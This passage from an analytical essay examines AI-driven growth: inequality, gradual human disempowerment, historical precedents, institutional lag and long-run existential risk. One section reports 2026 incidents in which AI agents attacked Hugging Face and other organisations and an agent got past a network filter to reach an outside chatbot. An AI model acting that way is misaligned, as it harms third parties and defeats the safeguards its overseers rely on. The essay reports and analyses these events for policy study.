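Countries could diverge in the same way. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing equipment that makes their cheap labour more productive, which would not work if labour were worthless. In an interview, Forethought's *will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell also discusses whether autocracies could outgrow democracies. An autocracy that made its people save 90% of their returns would pull ahead of a democracy that saved 50%, just as the first saver does.

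In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) found it hard to keep track of the separate parts of the argument, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax on capital. A robot that earns 40% of its cost each year but loses a quarter of its value to wear gives its owner a return of only 15%. Trammell and Patel themselves expect equipment to become obsolete faster as technology speeds up, so the owners' wealth would grow more slowly than their share of total income suggests.

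Even if labour's share of income is tiny, wages need not be low either. Suppose workers now receive 60 out of an output of 100. If output rose a hundredfold to 10,000 and people spent 5% of it on work they wanted other people to do, workers would receive 500. This would not be full automation, because some jobs would still need a person. Nobody knows whether buyers would insist on a human nurse or singer if a machine were better and almost free. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* is hopeful about people who produce content, but admits that this may be wishful thinking.

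The blogger Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd. The biggest one here is that property rights would survive. A family owns its robots only as long as the courts, the police and the robots themselves respect its claim to them.

Korinek and Stiglitz consider a scenario in which people cannot assert ownership over AI systems and the systems act for themselves. The systems multiply faster than people and bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford to raise enough children to replace themselves. One remedy would be to forbid people to sell their land and energy rights to AI systems, creating what they call a human "reservation". They concede that this would work only if the systems respected those rights.

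### Whether growth would stop for lack of customers

Companies can still find buyers, and growth can continue, if workers lose their wages, because every dollar of output is also a dollar of somebody's income. Suppose output is 100, and wages fall from 60 to 10 while profits rise from 40 to 90. Total spending stays at 100 if the owners spend or invest everything they receive, or if the state taxes part of it and spends that. Spending shifts from supermarkets to companies that build data centres, power stations and yachts.

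Total demand falls only if owners try to save more than firms want to invest. If owners consume 40 of their income of 90 and save the other 50, but firms want to invest only 30, output worth 20 goes unsold and firms cut production. A central bank can encourage investment by lowering interest rates, and a government can borrow the idle savings and spend them, but both may do too little or act too late.

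Korinek and Stiglitz cite research that attributes the Great Depression partly to rising farm productivity. Crop prices and farm incomes fell, so farmers bought less from the cities and could not afford to retrain and move there. Most economists put more of the blame on bank failures and monetary policy, but the farm story is still a plausible example of how a change in who earns income can cause a slump.

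A lasting shortage of demand is least likely when growth is explosive, because such growth requires so much investment. A lack of customers could therefore interrupt growth but not limit it permanently. The economy could keep making machines that make more machines even if most people took no part in it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system rebelling. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without people. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because it has always been there. AI would remove it and also make deliberate steering harder.

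Firms that let AI choose their investments, suppliers and staff would be faster and cheaper than firms that kept people in charge, and would take business from them. As wages disappeared, strikes and boycotts would lose their power, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. People might still become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and some necessities would become unaffordable.

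Culture has also depended on people, because ideas and customs needed somebody to pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would no longer hold if AI systems wrote, selected and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and social media posts about it entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now reproduce this behaviour after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread mostly through people who found it fascinating, so the example is weak evidence that culture could spread without people.

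The argument is most convincing for the state. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which gave even autocrats some reason to educate people and keep them content. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would resemble a rentier state, which gets its money from sources such as oil and depends less on its citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, a risk that a government with automated forces would not face.

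Using the state to fix the economic problem can make things worse by creating a political one. If the state shares out the profits from AI, citizens come to rely on it for income when it no longer needs them.

The idea that states serve only the people they need has counterexamples. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners no longer work, yet most democracies treat them fairly well because they vote. However, Norway still needs its people's work, and pensioners live among workers and soldiers whose cooperation the state needs. No state in history has needed almost nobody, so the claim that people would lose their influence permanently goes well beyond the evidence.

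Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive because power can also come from the ability to destroy, and AI might put dangerous weapons within many people's reach. They hope the public can have enough of this power to demand a say, but not enough to destroy the world. This seems a poor foundation for democracy, because the same danger would give rulers an excuse to watch everyone, which AI would make easy.

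*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects, more practically, that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People who are losing their livelihoods may interrupt it, as voters have begun to do with data centres. Citizens could also use AI to study legislation, organise and expose officials. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued, however, that companies will use their growing wealth to influence both the law and public opinion. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether people act while they still have leverage.

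### What happened when machines displaced workers before

Output can grow for decades before workers see much of the benefit. In a 2009 article, the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%.

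Allen argued that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, which took decades to accumulate. In the meantime profits rose, and wages caught up once there was enough capital to raise the demand for workers. The size of the pause in wage growth depends on the wage and price records used, and Gregory Clark's figures show workers gaining considerably more. If Allen is right, though, full automation would remove the process that ended the pause, because accumulating capital would no longer raise the demand for workers.

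In the Swing riots of 1830–1832, farm workers in southern England set fires and smashed threshing machines in more than 3,000 incidents. Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the unrest by comparing the locations of machines mentioned in newspaper advertisements and farm surveys with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of the parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of those without.

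This comparison could understate the effect if farmers avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow in Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with no heavy soil had about twice as many machines as parishes with only heavy soil. The parishes with no heavy soil were no more prone to riots before 1830, but they were more prone in the years that followed.

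Using only the differences in machine numbers that soil explains, they estimated that each machine led to more than six extra riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simpler analysis. The evidence that machines increased rioting is more convincing than the estimates of how much, and the higher figure is hard to take literally. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshers had advertised one, so the sources missed most machines and each recorded machine probably stands for several. Wheat-growing parishes may also have differed in other ways that made unrest more likely.

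In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, presumably because displaced workers could find other jobs there. Under full automation, they would have no other jobs to move to. The army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but Caprettini and Voth credit the unrest with starting a period of political reform. A government with automated forces might suppress riots without having to make concessions afterwards.

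AI has caused nothing on this scale so far, but it may be affecting young workers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used payroll records to compare jobs by their exposure to AI. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13% in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

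Factors other than AI could also be the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic cut back. The Stanford team still found a gap after excluding technology firms and allowing for changes that affected all of a firm's staff. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours up to 2024. Both results could be right if employers keep their existing staff but hire fewer beginners.

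Kulveit and colleagues describe how firms that expect AI to take over a task have less reason to train people for it, even before AI can do it. Young people could then lose opportunities because of a forecast that might be wrong.

### What would keep a settlement in force

Paying everyone enough to live on would be easier than giving the people who control the rest of the output a reason to keep paying. American output is now about $90,000 per person, so a basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) of $18,000 would take a fifth of it. If output per person rose tenfold, the same payment would take 2%.

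A basic income depends on the government in power. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the payment, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature had to approve the money each year. Alaskans could still vote for a different government, and the state still needed their work. A basic income would also have to keep up with the price of land and energy, as Korinek and Stiglitz note, or competition from machines could make it worthless.

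Public ownership would give people a claim on profits instead of an allowance. However, a public fund's share of wealth could shrink if it paid out too much. Suppose the fund starts with half of all wealth, earns 20% a year and pays out half of its return, while private owners earn the same return and reinvest 90% of theirs. After 20 years the fund owns only a fifth of the total. To keep its share, it would have to reinvest as large a fraction of its return as the richest private owners do, or the state would have to tax them. If people held shares individually instead, some would sell them and leave their descendants with nothing. The state could forbid sales or limit how much people spend each year. A single national fund would also give enormous power to whoever controls the government, because they could decide how its shares are voted.

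Trammell and Patel prefer a progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. People generally care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than taxing wealth people plan to spend. Once labour is no longer needed, growth would come mainly from accumulating capital, so any tax that reduces saving would slow growth more than it does today.

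The greater danger is that capital would leave. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she puts all her returns into the other. She would have twice as much in the low-tax country after about eight years at a 5% return, or just over two years at 20%. Governments would therefore have to coordinate, but a country that refused might attract so much capital that it outgrew the rest and could ignore their sanctions. A tax on land and other natural resources avoids this problem, but it cannot raise more than they earn, which is now only about 5% of world income. In Korinek and Stiglitz's analysis, that share would rise as land became the main limit on growth, so a land tax would raise the most money in the later stages.

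All of these arrangements would be easier to set up while employers and armies still need people. Personal shares, and taxes that keep capital widely spread, have one political advantage over a basic income: they leave people with property, which they can use to pay for lawyers, newspapers and election campaigns if somebody tries to take it away. People who have only a basic income can lose it and the means to defend it at the same time.

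## Change that outruns a society's ability to adjust

A tax on capital or a public fund takes years to design and pass, and by then the economy may no longer resemble the one its designers had in mind. Whether a society stays stable therefore depends on how fast its conditions change and how fast people, firms, courts and governments respond. A firm can change its prices overnight but needs years to replace its factories. Learning a trade or taking a lawsuit through its appeals can also take several years. When growth is faster, more happens during each of these delays, even if the delays themselves get no longer.

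### Growth multiplied by delay

The usual equation for logistic growth assumes that a quantity slows down at once as it nears its ceiling. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson added a delay, so that growth responds to how near the ceiling the quantity was some time ago:

dX/dt = rX(t)[1 − X(t − T)/K]

X is the quantity, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate far below the ceiling, and T is the delay. What happens depends on r multiplied by T:

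- **Below about 0.37**, X approaches the ceiling smoothly.
- **Between 0.37 and 1.57**, X overshoots, swings above and below the ceiling, and eventually settles.
- **Above 1.57**, X overshoots and crashes again and again without ever settling.

With a delay of ten years, growth of 2% a year gives a product of 0.2, so there is no overshoot. Overshoot begins at just under 4% a year, and above about 17% the swings never die out. At 30% the product is 2.6, and crashes are repeated and violent. If the delay is only one year, even 30% growth settles smoothly.

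A society has many ceilings and many ways of responding, so these thresholds do not carry over to a real economy. But the model explains why an institution's good record under slow growth is weak evidence of how it would perform under fast growth. An institution that takes ten years to respond could work well for a century at 2% growth and fail at 20% without getting any worse.

### Does fast growth cause unrest?

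The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) that rapid growth is destabilizing because it shifts wealth faster than it shifts social standing and political power. People who have just become rich may find that they still have little influence, while people who are losing ground resent it, so both have reasons to attack the existing order. Growth also loosens people's ties to families, castes and guilds, and it draws them into cities, where agitation is easier. American officials in the early 1960s widely believed the opposite, that poverty bred revolution and growth would bring stability.

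Rapid growth can even make most people poorer for a time, because investment leaves less for consumption, prices may rise faster than wages, and the gains may go to a few people. Suppose five families each earn 20. If one family's income rises to 50 and the others' fall to 15, average income rises by 10% while the median falls by a quarter. The lost consumption would matter far more in a growth explosion, because very fast growth needs so much investment.

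Olson's examples included Russia before 1917, Cuba before Castro, and Czechoslovakia. A 2006 retrospective in The American Interest, with the same title as his article, calls the general argument at least half right but some of the evidence silly. For example, Olson cited the rise in Czechoslovakia's Communist vote during the 1950s, when the government controlled the elections. West Germany and Japan grew very fast after 1945 without upheaval, which the retrospective attributes to clear rules that the Allies had largely imposed. Olson chose cases that fitted his argument, so they show that growth can destabilise a country but not how often it does. He himself thought it absurd to explain instability by growth alone.

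The political scientist Samuel Huntington put more weight on institutions in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). In his account, cities, schools and newspapers raise people's hopes faster than the economy can satisfy them, though growth itself reduces their frustration. Frustrated people who cannot get ahead turn to politics, and disorder follows if parties, courts and parliaments have developed too slowly to absorb their demands. Huntington wrote that "modernity breeds stability, but modernization breeds instability", so a society could go through a dangerous transition before reaching a stable end-state. His theory is hard to test because it is tempting to infer from a government's fall that its institutions were weak.

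The economist Benjamin Friedman defended growth in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). People compare their incomes with their own past incomes and with other people's. When most are better off than they used to be, they worry less about others catching up. Friedman found that tolerance and democracy tended to advance in such periods and retreat when living standards stagnated. He acknowledged the Great Depression as a major exception in the United States, where it led to the New Deal. His argument requires most people to share in the growth, but four of the five families in the example would experience a slump.

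Studies of civil war give more direct evidence, but it is disputed. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti (2004) studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. Because war also damages economies, they used changes in rainfall to isolate the effect of income on conflict. They estimated that a drop in growth of five percentage points raised the likelihood of conflict the following year by half. In a 2011 comment, Antonio Ciccone showed that this result depended on how they measured rainfall shocks, and that conflict was unrelated to rainfall in newer data.

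Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) found that both falling and rising incomes could increase violence in Colombia. When coffee prices fell in the 1990s, violence rose more in the areas that grew coffee. When oil prices rose, violence rose more in the areas that produced oil. They argue that coffee employs many people, so lower wages make joining an armed group more attractive, while oil employs few but creates revenue worth fighting over. Growth driven by machines that need few workers would resemble the oil boom more than a rise in coffee prices. These findings are compatible with Olson's view that rapid decline, like rapid growth, destabilises societies.

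### Cities that must innovate ever faster

Growth may also need faster and faster adjustment to continue. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), using data on cities in the United States, China and Europe. They found that many quantities Y roughly follow Y = Y₀N^β, where N is a city's population, Y₀ is a constant, and β is the elasticity of Y with respect to N.

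| Quantity | β | Amount per resident in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 | 12% more |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Housing, US | 1.00 | The same |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 11% less |
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 | 15% less |

Larger cities need less infrastructure per person, while activities that depend on people meeting one another, including crime, grow faster than population. People also walk faster in larger cities.

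To turn this into a theory of growth, Bettencourt and colleagues suppose that a city spends its resources on maintaining its residents, at a cost of R each per year, and on adding new ones, at a cost of E each. That gives Y₀N^β = RN + E dN/dt, or

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

If β is below 1, upkeep eventually absorbs all the resources and the population levels off. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, each new resident raises the surplus per person, so the growth rate keeps rising. For example, if β is 1.2 and a city's resources exceed its upkeep by 10%, then once the population doubles, resources exceed upkeep by 26% and the city grows 2.6 times as fast. As in hyperbolic growth, the population reaches infinity at a finite date.

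Resources run out long before then. Once they no longer cover upkeep, the city shrinks, produces less per person, and shrinks further. A major innovation can prevent this by changing the constants in the equation and starting a new growth curve. But the city is now larger, so its next crisis arrives sooner. The time available is proportional to 1/N^(β − 1), and Bettencourt and colleagues estimate it at very roughly 50 years for a city of a million people.

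"Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities" found shorter and shorter periods of accelerating growth in New York's history, which fitted its growth equation with a β of 1.09. These periods shorten far more slowly than talk of accelerating crises suggests. At that β, multiplying the population by ten shortens a 50-year period only to 41 years, and at a β of 1.2 it would shorten it to 32.

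### The dispute over the city data

Critics have questioned whether β is above 1. *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Shalizi, 2011) reproduced the American exponent for output, 1.12, but found that the scaling formula explains little. The formula predicts a typical city's output per person to within about 26%, compared with 30% for guessing the national average. A curve that levels off in large cities fits the data equally well and would remove the infinity. In the 133 cities with complete data, the effect of size disappeared once Shalizi allowed for the share of four specialist industries, such as finance.

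The answer also depends on how researchers define a city. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in more than 20,000 ways. Most quantities, including total income, rose in proportion to population whichever boundaries they used. For patents, β was above 1 when they included all towns of at least 10,000 people, but they could not distinguish it from 1 when they included only those above 50,000. *Rich and Poor Cities in Europe* (2016) offers a way to reconcile such results, suggesting that output rises faster than population only while an economy is developing rapidly.

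A deeper problem with the growth equation is that it describes how one city changes over time, but the estimates of β come from comparing different cities at one date. Suppose people earn $40,000 each in a city of one million and $44,000 each in a city of two million. Comparing the two gives a β of about 1.14, even if earnings per person in each city stay the same as it grows.

*Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) shows how much scaling exponents can differ between comparing cities at one time and following each city over time. Across 363 American metropolitan areas, the exponent for wages was about 1.13 in 2006, but following the same areas from 1969 to 2015 gave an average between 4 and 5. Much of that gap probably reflects wages rising nationwide rather than the productivity of extra residents. The two methods also give different results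 for built-up land, which grows roughly in proportion to population within each city but has exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 in comparisons between cities. An earlier study of traffic delays, *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (2017), found no common pattern in how individual cities changed.

Swedish wage records give Bettencourt and colleagues some support. *Scaling trajectories of cities* estimates that average wages rise by 9.4% when a city's population doubles over time, compared with a difference of 3.9% between cities of different sizes. The result was not robust for labour markets with fewer than 75,000 people. It is reasonable to think that growing cities often become more productive per person, but the argument about crises depends on β staying above 1 through successive innovations, which nobody has shown.

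### Burning out or choosing to stop

In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, Wong and Bartlett (2022) extend the theory from cities to whole civilisations. They suppose that the internet is turning the world into a single city with a β above 1. The civilisation would then need innovations at shorter and shorter intervals until it missed one and collapsed, an outcome they call burnout. To escape, it would have to recognise the danger early enough and put stability and well-being ahead of growth. They offer this as an explanation of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of alien civilisations, because some would have collapsed and the rest would have stopped expanding.

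If the interval is roughly 50 years for a city of a million people, scaling it to a city of eight billion would give about 22 years with a β of 1.09 and 8 years with a β of 1.2. Because the interval depends on population, it would stop shrinking once population peaked, unless N came to count something other than people. Wong and Bartlett suggest that interactions between machines might come to dominate and raise β.

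They also calculate that, with a β between 1 and 2, the intervals have an infinite sum, so a civilisation that always innovated in time could last forever. This holds if each cycle adds about the same number of people. If each cycle doubled the population instead, then at a β of 1.2 each interval would be 13% shorter than the last. If the first lasted 50 years, infinitely many would fit into less than 390 years. This would meet Ord's condition on generation times, so survival would require infinitely many innovations by a fixed date.

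Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, generously accept the city data but doubt that they reveal anything about civilisations. They reply that the abandoned cities Wong and Bartlett mention, such as Angkor and Babylon, were local collapses, after which neighbouring or later societies took over much of the knowledge and resources. Societies can also learn from those that meet a crisis first, as other countries did from the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. This objection is good at ordinary speeds but weaker when change is fast and worldwide, because a country that once had ten years to learn from the leader's mistakes might have only one.

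Wong and Bartlett cite three cases as evidence that people can change course: the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the reduction in nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to under 14,000, and the 1982 moratorium on whaling. These examples of adjustment are encouraging, but in each case governments restricted one dangerous activity while their economies kept growing, so none is an example of a society giving up growth. Adjustment also took time in the ozone case, where scientists published their warning in 1974 and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

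### A century of progress in ten years

To illustrate the problem, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse imagine, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), all the scientific and political changes from 1925 to 2025 taking place in the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. People walk on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had faced a 24-hour deadline, he and the others would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

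Acceleration causes difficulty when it is uneven, with technology speeding up more than human thinking. If everything happened ten times as fast, including thought and conversation, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare uneven acceleration to a century with the usual amount of technological change in which people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

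They expect AI to bring the largest speedups in mathematics, computer science and other work that relies on reasoning or simulation. Drug trials and particle physics would speed up less because they need slow or expensive experiments. People would still need time to understand new facts, and many institutions follow fixed schedules. In 2020 the US medicines regulator held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' notice. Elections follow even slower schedules. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a president with a four-year term would govern through 40 years' worth of change.

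MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Weak links could make the effect on output much smaller, but governments would face a milder form of the same problem even if progress only doubled in speed.

### Whether AI could speed up the response too

AI could also help people decide and defend themselves faster. It might forecast the effects of a policy, check claims, look for compromises between hostile governments or monitor compliance with a treaty. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Higher incomes might also help, since richer societies tend to spend more on safety.

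How much this helps depends on the steps that AI does not shorten. Suppose a law takes two years to pass, one for analysis and drafting and one for consultation and voting. If AI does the first part instantly, the law takes one year. But if technology is advancing ten times as fast, that year brings as much change as ten years used to, five times as much as the two-year process used to face. Parliaments can pass emergency laws within days, so some of the remaining delay is a choice. But they save time partly by hearing fewer objections, and the ones they don't hear might have revealed mistakes.

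Some steps in defence are slow. An AI system might find and repair a flaw in widely used software within minutes, but a hospital that takes three weeks to install the repair remains vulnerable during that time. Officials may also refuse good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that governments already choose many advisers for loyalty or shared ideology, even though they could consult impartial experts.

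They conclude that people can leave some problems to future AI but not others. Searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better. But an agreement to share power may be possible only in advance. A country in a race to build superintelligence might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, and its rival might feel the same. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to share. Other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might try to seize power with the help of less advanced systems.

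### The incidents and pauses of 2026

AI companies had to adjust quickly in 2026, when their systems attacked outsiders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported.

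Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August ("Path to Astra", September 2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post "Improving our alignment and security efforts". On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

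Eight days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for more time in "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026). He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" also called for a slowdown. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

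The companies responded within days or weeks, much faster than a legislature usually can, because each could switch off its own computers without anyone else's consent. Noticing and disclosing a problem could take longer. About three months passed between Anthropic's earliest incidents and its announcement. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 131 days, it grows by more than 60% in three months.

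The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI started its delayed training run. The new safeguards may have missed an important weakness, or the company may have become better at noticing smaller problems. The public record does not show which explanation is right, and it depends heavily on what the companies chose to disclose, although METR investigated the Hugging Face attack independently.

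The episode also cannot show how a whole society would cope with explosive growth, because the economy was not growing explosively. It involved a few companies, over a few months, and problems they could address by stopping their own work. The pauses were short, and nobody knows what would have happened without them. Pauses would also set companies back further if research moved faster. At ten times the current speed, a company that paused for two weeks would lose as much progress as it would in a 20-week pause now, and a rival that kept working would gain that much on it.

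## What could make the resulting state last

An end-state has to survive every danger that arises, and over thousands of years even unlikely dangers will probably occur. A pause in training deals with only one danger at one company.

### Three meanings of "stable"

A society can be "stable" in three senses. It can return to its earlier condition after a disturbance, as a marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged. It can merely persist, as a marble on a flat table stays where it was last left. Or it can keep growing at a steady rate, like a savings account whose balance changes but always earns 3% a year.

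Physical limits rule out steady growth as a permanent condition, at least for energy use. A society on a plateau could still return to it after a disturbance, as a quantity that grows logistically returns to its ceiling. Near the ceiling, the gap shrinks at the rate r. If a war destroyed a tenth of output, the society would recover half the loss in about 35 years with r at 2%, but in just over two years with r at 30%. So a society that reached its plateau by explosive growth might recover from damage quickly, provided the machines and knowledge behind that growth survived. A large enough shock would destroy those too, and the society would no longer tend to return to the plateau.

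A society that merely persists has no way to undo damage, so each shock changes it permanently. The accumulated changes may be unimportant after a decade but matter a great deal after ten thousand years.

### Survival needs a falling hazard rate

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that a catastrophe ends the process. The chance of surviving until a given date is exp(−∫h dt), which is e (about 2.718) raised to minus the total hazard over the years until then. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the total after 1,000 years is 1, so the chance of survival is 37%. After 10,000 years the total is 10, and the chance is less than one in 20,000.

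If the annual hazard starts at 0.1% and halves every 50 years, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.072, so the chance of surviving forever is about 93%. But a falling hazard is not always enough, as two of the paths in this table show.

| Hazard rate, starting at 0.1% a year | Survival to 1,000 years | To 10,000 years | To 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 37% | 0.005% | Practically 0 | 0 |
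| Half as high after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on | 79% | 63% | 40% | 0 |
| Halves every 50 years towards a floor of 0.001% | 92% | 84% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Halves every 50 years with no floor | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

Any society confined to one planet probably faces some minimum risk of extinction from natural disasters. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that such disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity. At exactly that rate, and with no other dangers, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 600,000 years. The dangers people create are currently much larger, so whether an end-state could last depends mostly on those.

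### Whether faster growth lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing down in response to dangerous technology often raises the total risk. They start with "state risk", which depends only on the level of technology a society has reached. The total risk is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. Suppose a society has to cross a dangerous stretch where the hazard is 0.5% a year. Its chance of survival is 61% if crossing takes 100 years and 78% if it takes 50. A society that stops halfway continues to face the 0.5% hazard every year and eventually perishes.

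Stopping earlier, at a safer level, only makes the wait longer. A disaster that returned the world to its 1924 condition might lower the hazard for a while, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again.

This argument assumes that technology eventually becomes safe. The paper's second model gives an economic reason why it might. Let A be the most that a society could consume, and x the share it does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, through spending or through bans on risky products. The hazard rate is

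h = cA^α x^β

where c is a constant, α is above zero, and β is greater than both α and 1. Better technology raises the hazard, and restraint lowers it. Because β is greater than α, a society that kept its consumption constant and used all further gains for safety would become steadily safer.

Whether people choose to do this depends on γ, which again measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as they get richer. If γ is above 1, rich people gain so little from further consumption that they give up more and more of it to stay alive. The hazard then rises with development at first but eventually falls, fast enough to make permanent survival possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar one for inequality. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, and a catastrophe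 is eventually certain.

In their simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows at 2% a year, and today's hazard is 0.1%. The hazard rises for about 25 more years and then falls, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. Their formulas imply that long-run consumption grows at only 0.8% a year, because safety takes a growing share of what the society could consume. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose today's hazard to match a much-quoted figure, so the 65% is an illustration rather than a forecast. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund focused on AI and could gain from faster growth, but anyone can check the algebra.

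### When speed adds to the danger

The result reverses if technology speeds up but safety improves at a rate that technology does not affect. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is proportional to A/(1 + t)², where t is time and the denominator reflects people getting better at managing danger. The total risk is finite if A grows roughly as the square root of time, but infinite if A grows as time to the power 1.5, which makes survival impossible. AI could have this effect if it made research much faster while laws and treaties still took years to negotiate.

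Trying new things also carries some danger, which the paper calls transition risk. Suppose a society has to run five experiments, each with a 2% chance of destroying it. Its chance of survival is about 90% whether it runs them in a year or a century, but lower if running several at once makes each more dangerous. Running none avoids this risk but does nothing about dangers that already exist. A later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), combines these effects. When haste adds to transition risk, some finite growth rate minimises total risk, and that rate is above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that this rate "may easily be high", but they do not claim that it has no upper limit.

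The second model also assumes a planner who weighs safety against consumption for everyone. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, one commenter objected that even rich governments build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. This is probably the most serious objection, because wealth does not remove that fear. Another commenter expected the hazard to drop almost to zero if growth stopped for 1,000 years, since nobody would be inventing new dangers. That seems too optimistic while thousands of nuclear warheads exist, but would be more plausible if people dismantled them first.

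### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat safety as something a rich society can pay for. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers inventions that money might not protect against. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

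His main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that a real bomb would need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. In the imagined world, banning physics research would fail because students would work out the secret, and nobody could confiscate all the glass. If one person in a million would use the weapon regardless of punishment, that would be about 8,000 people today.

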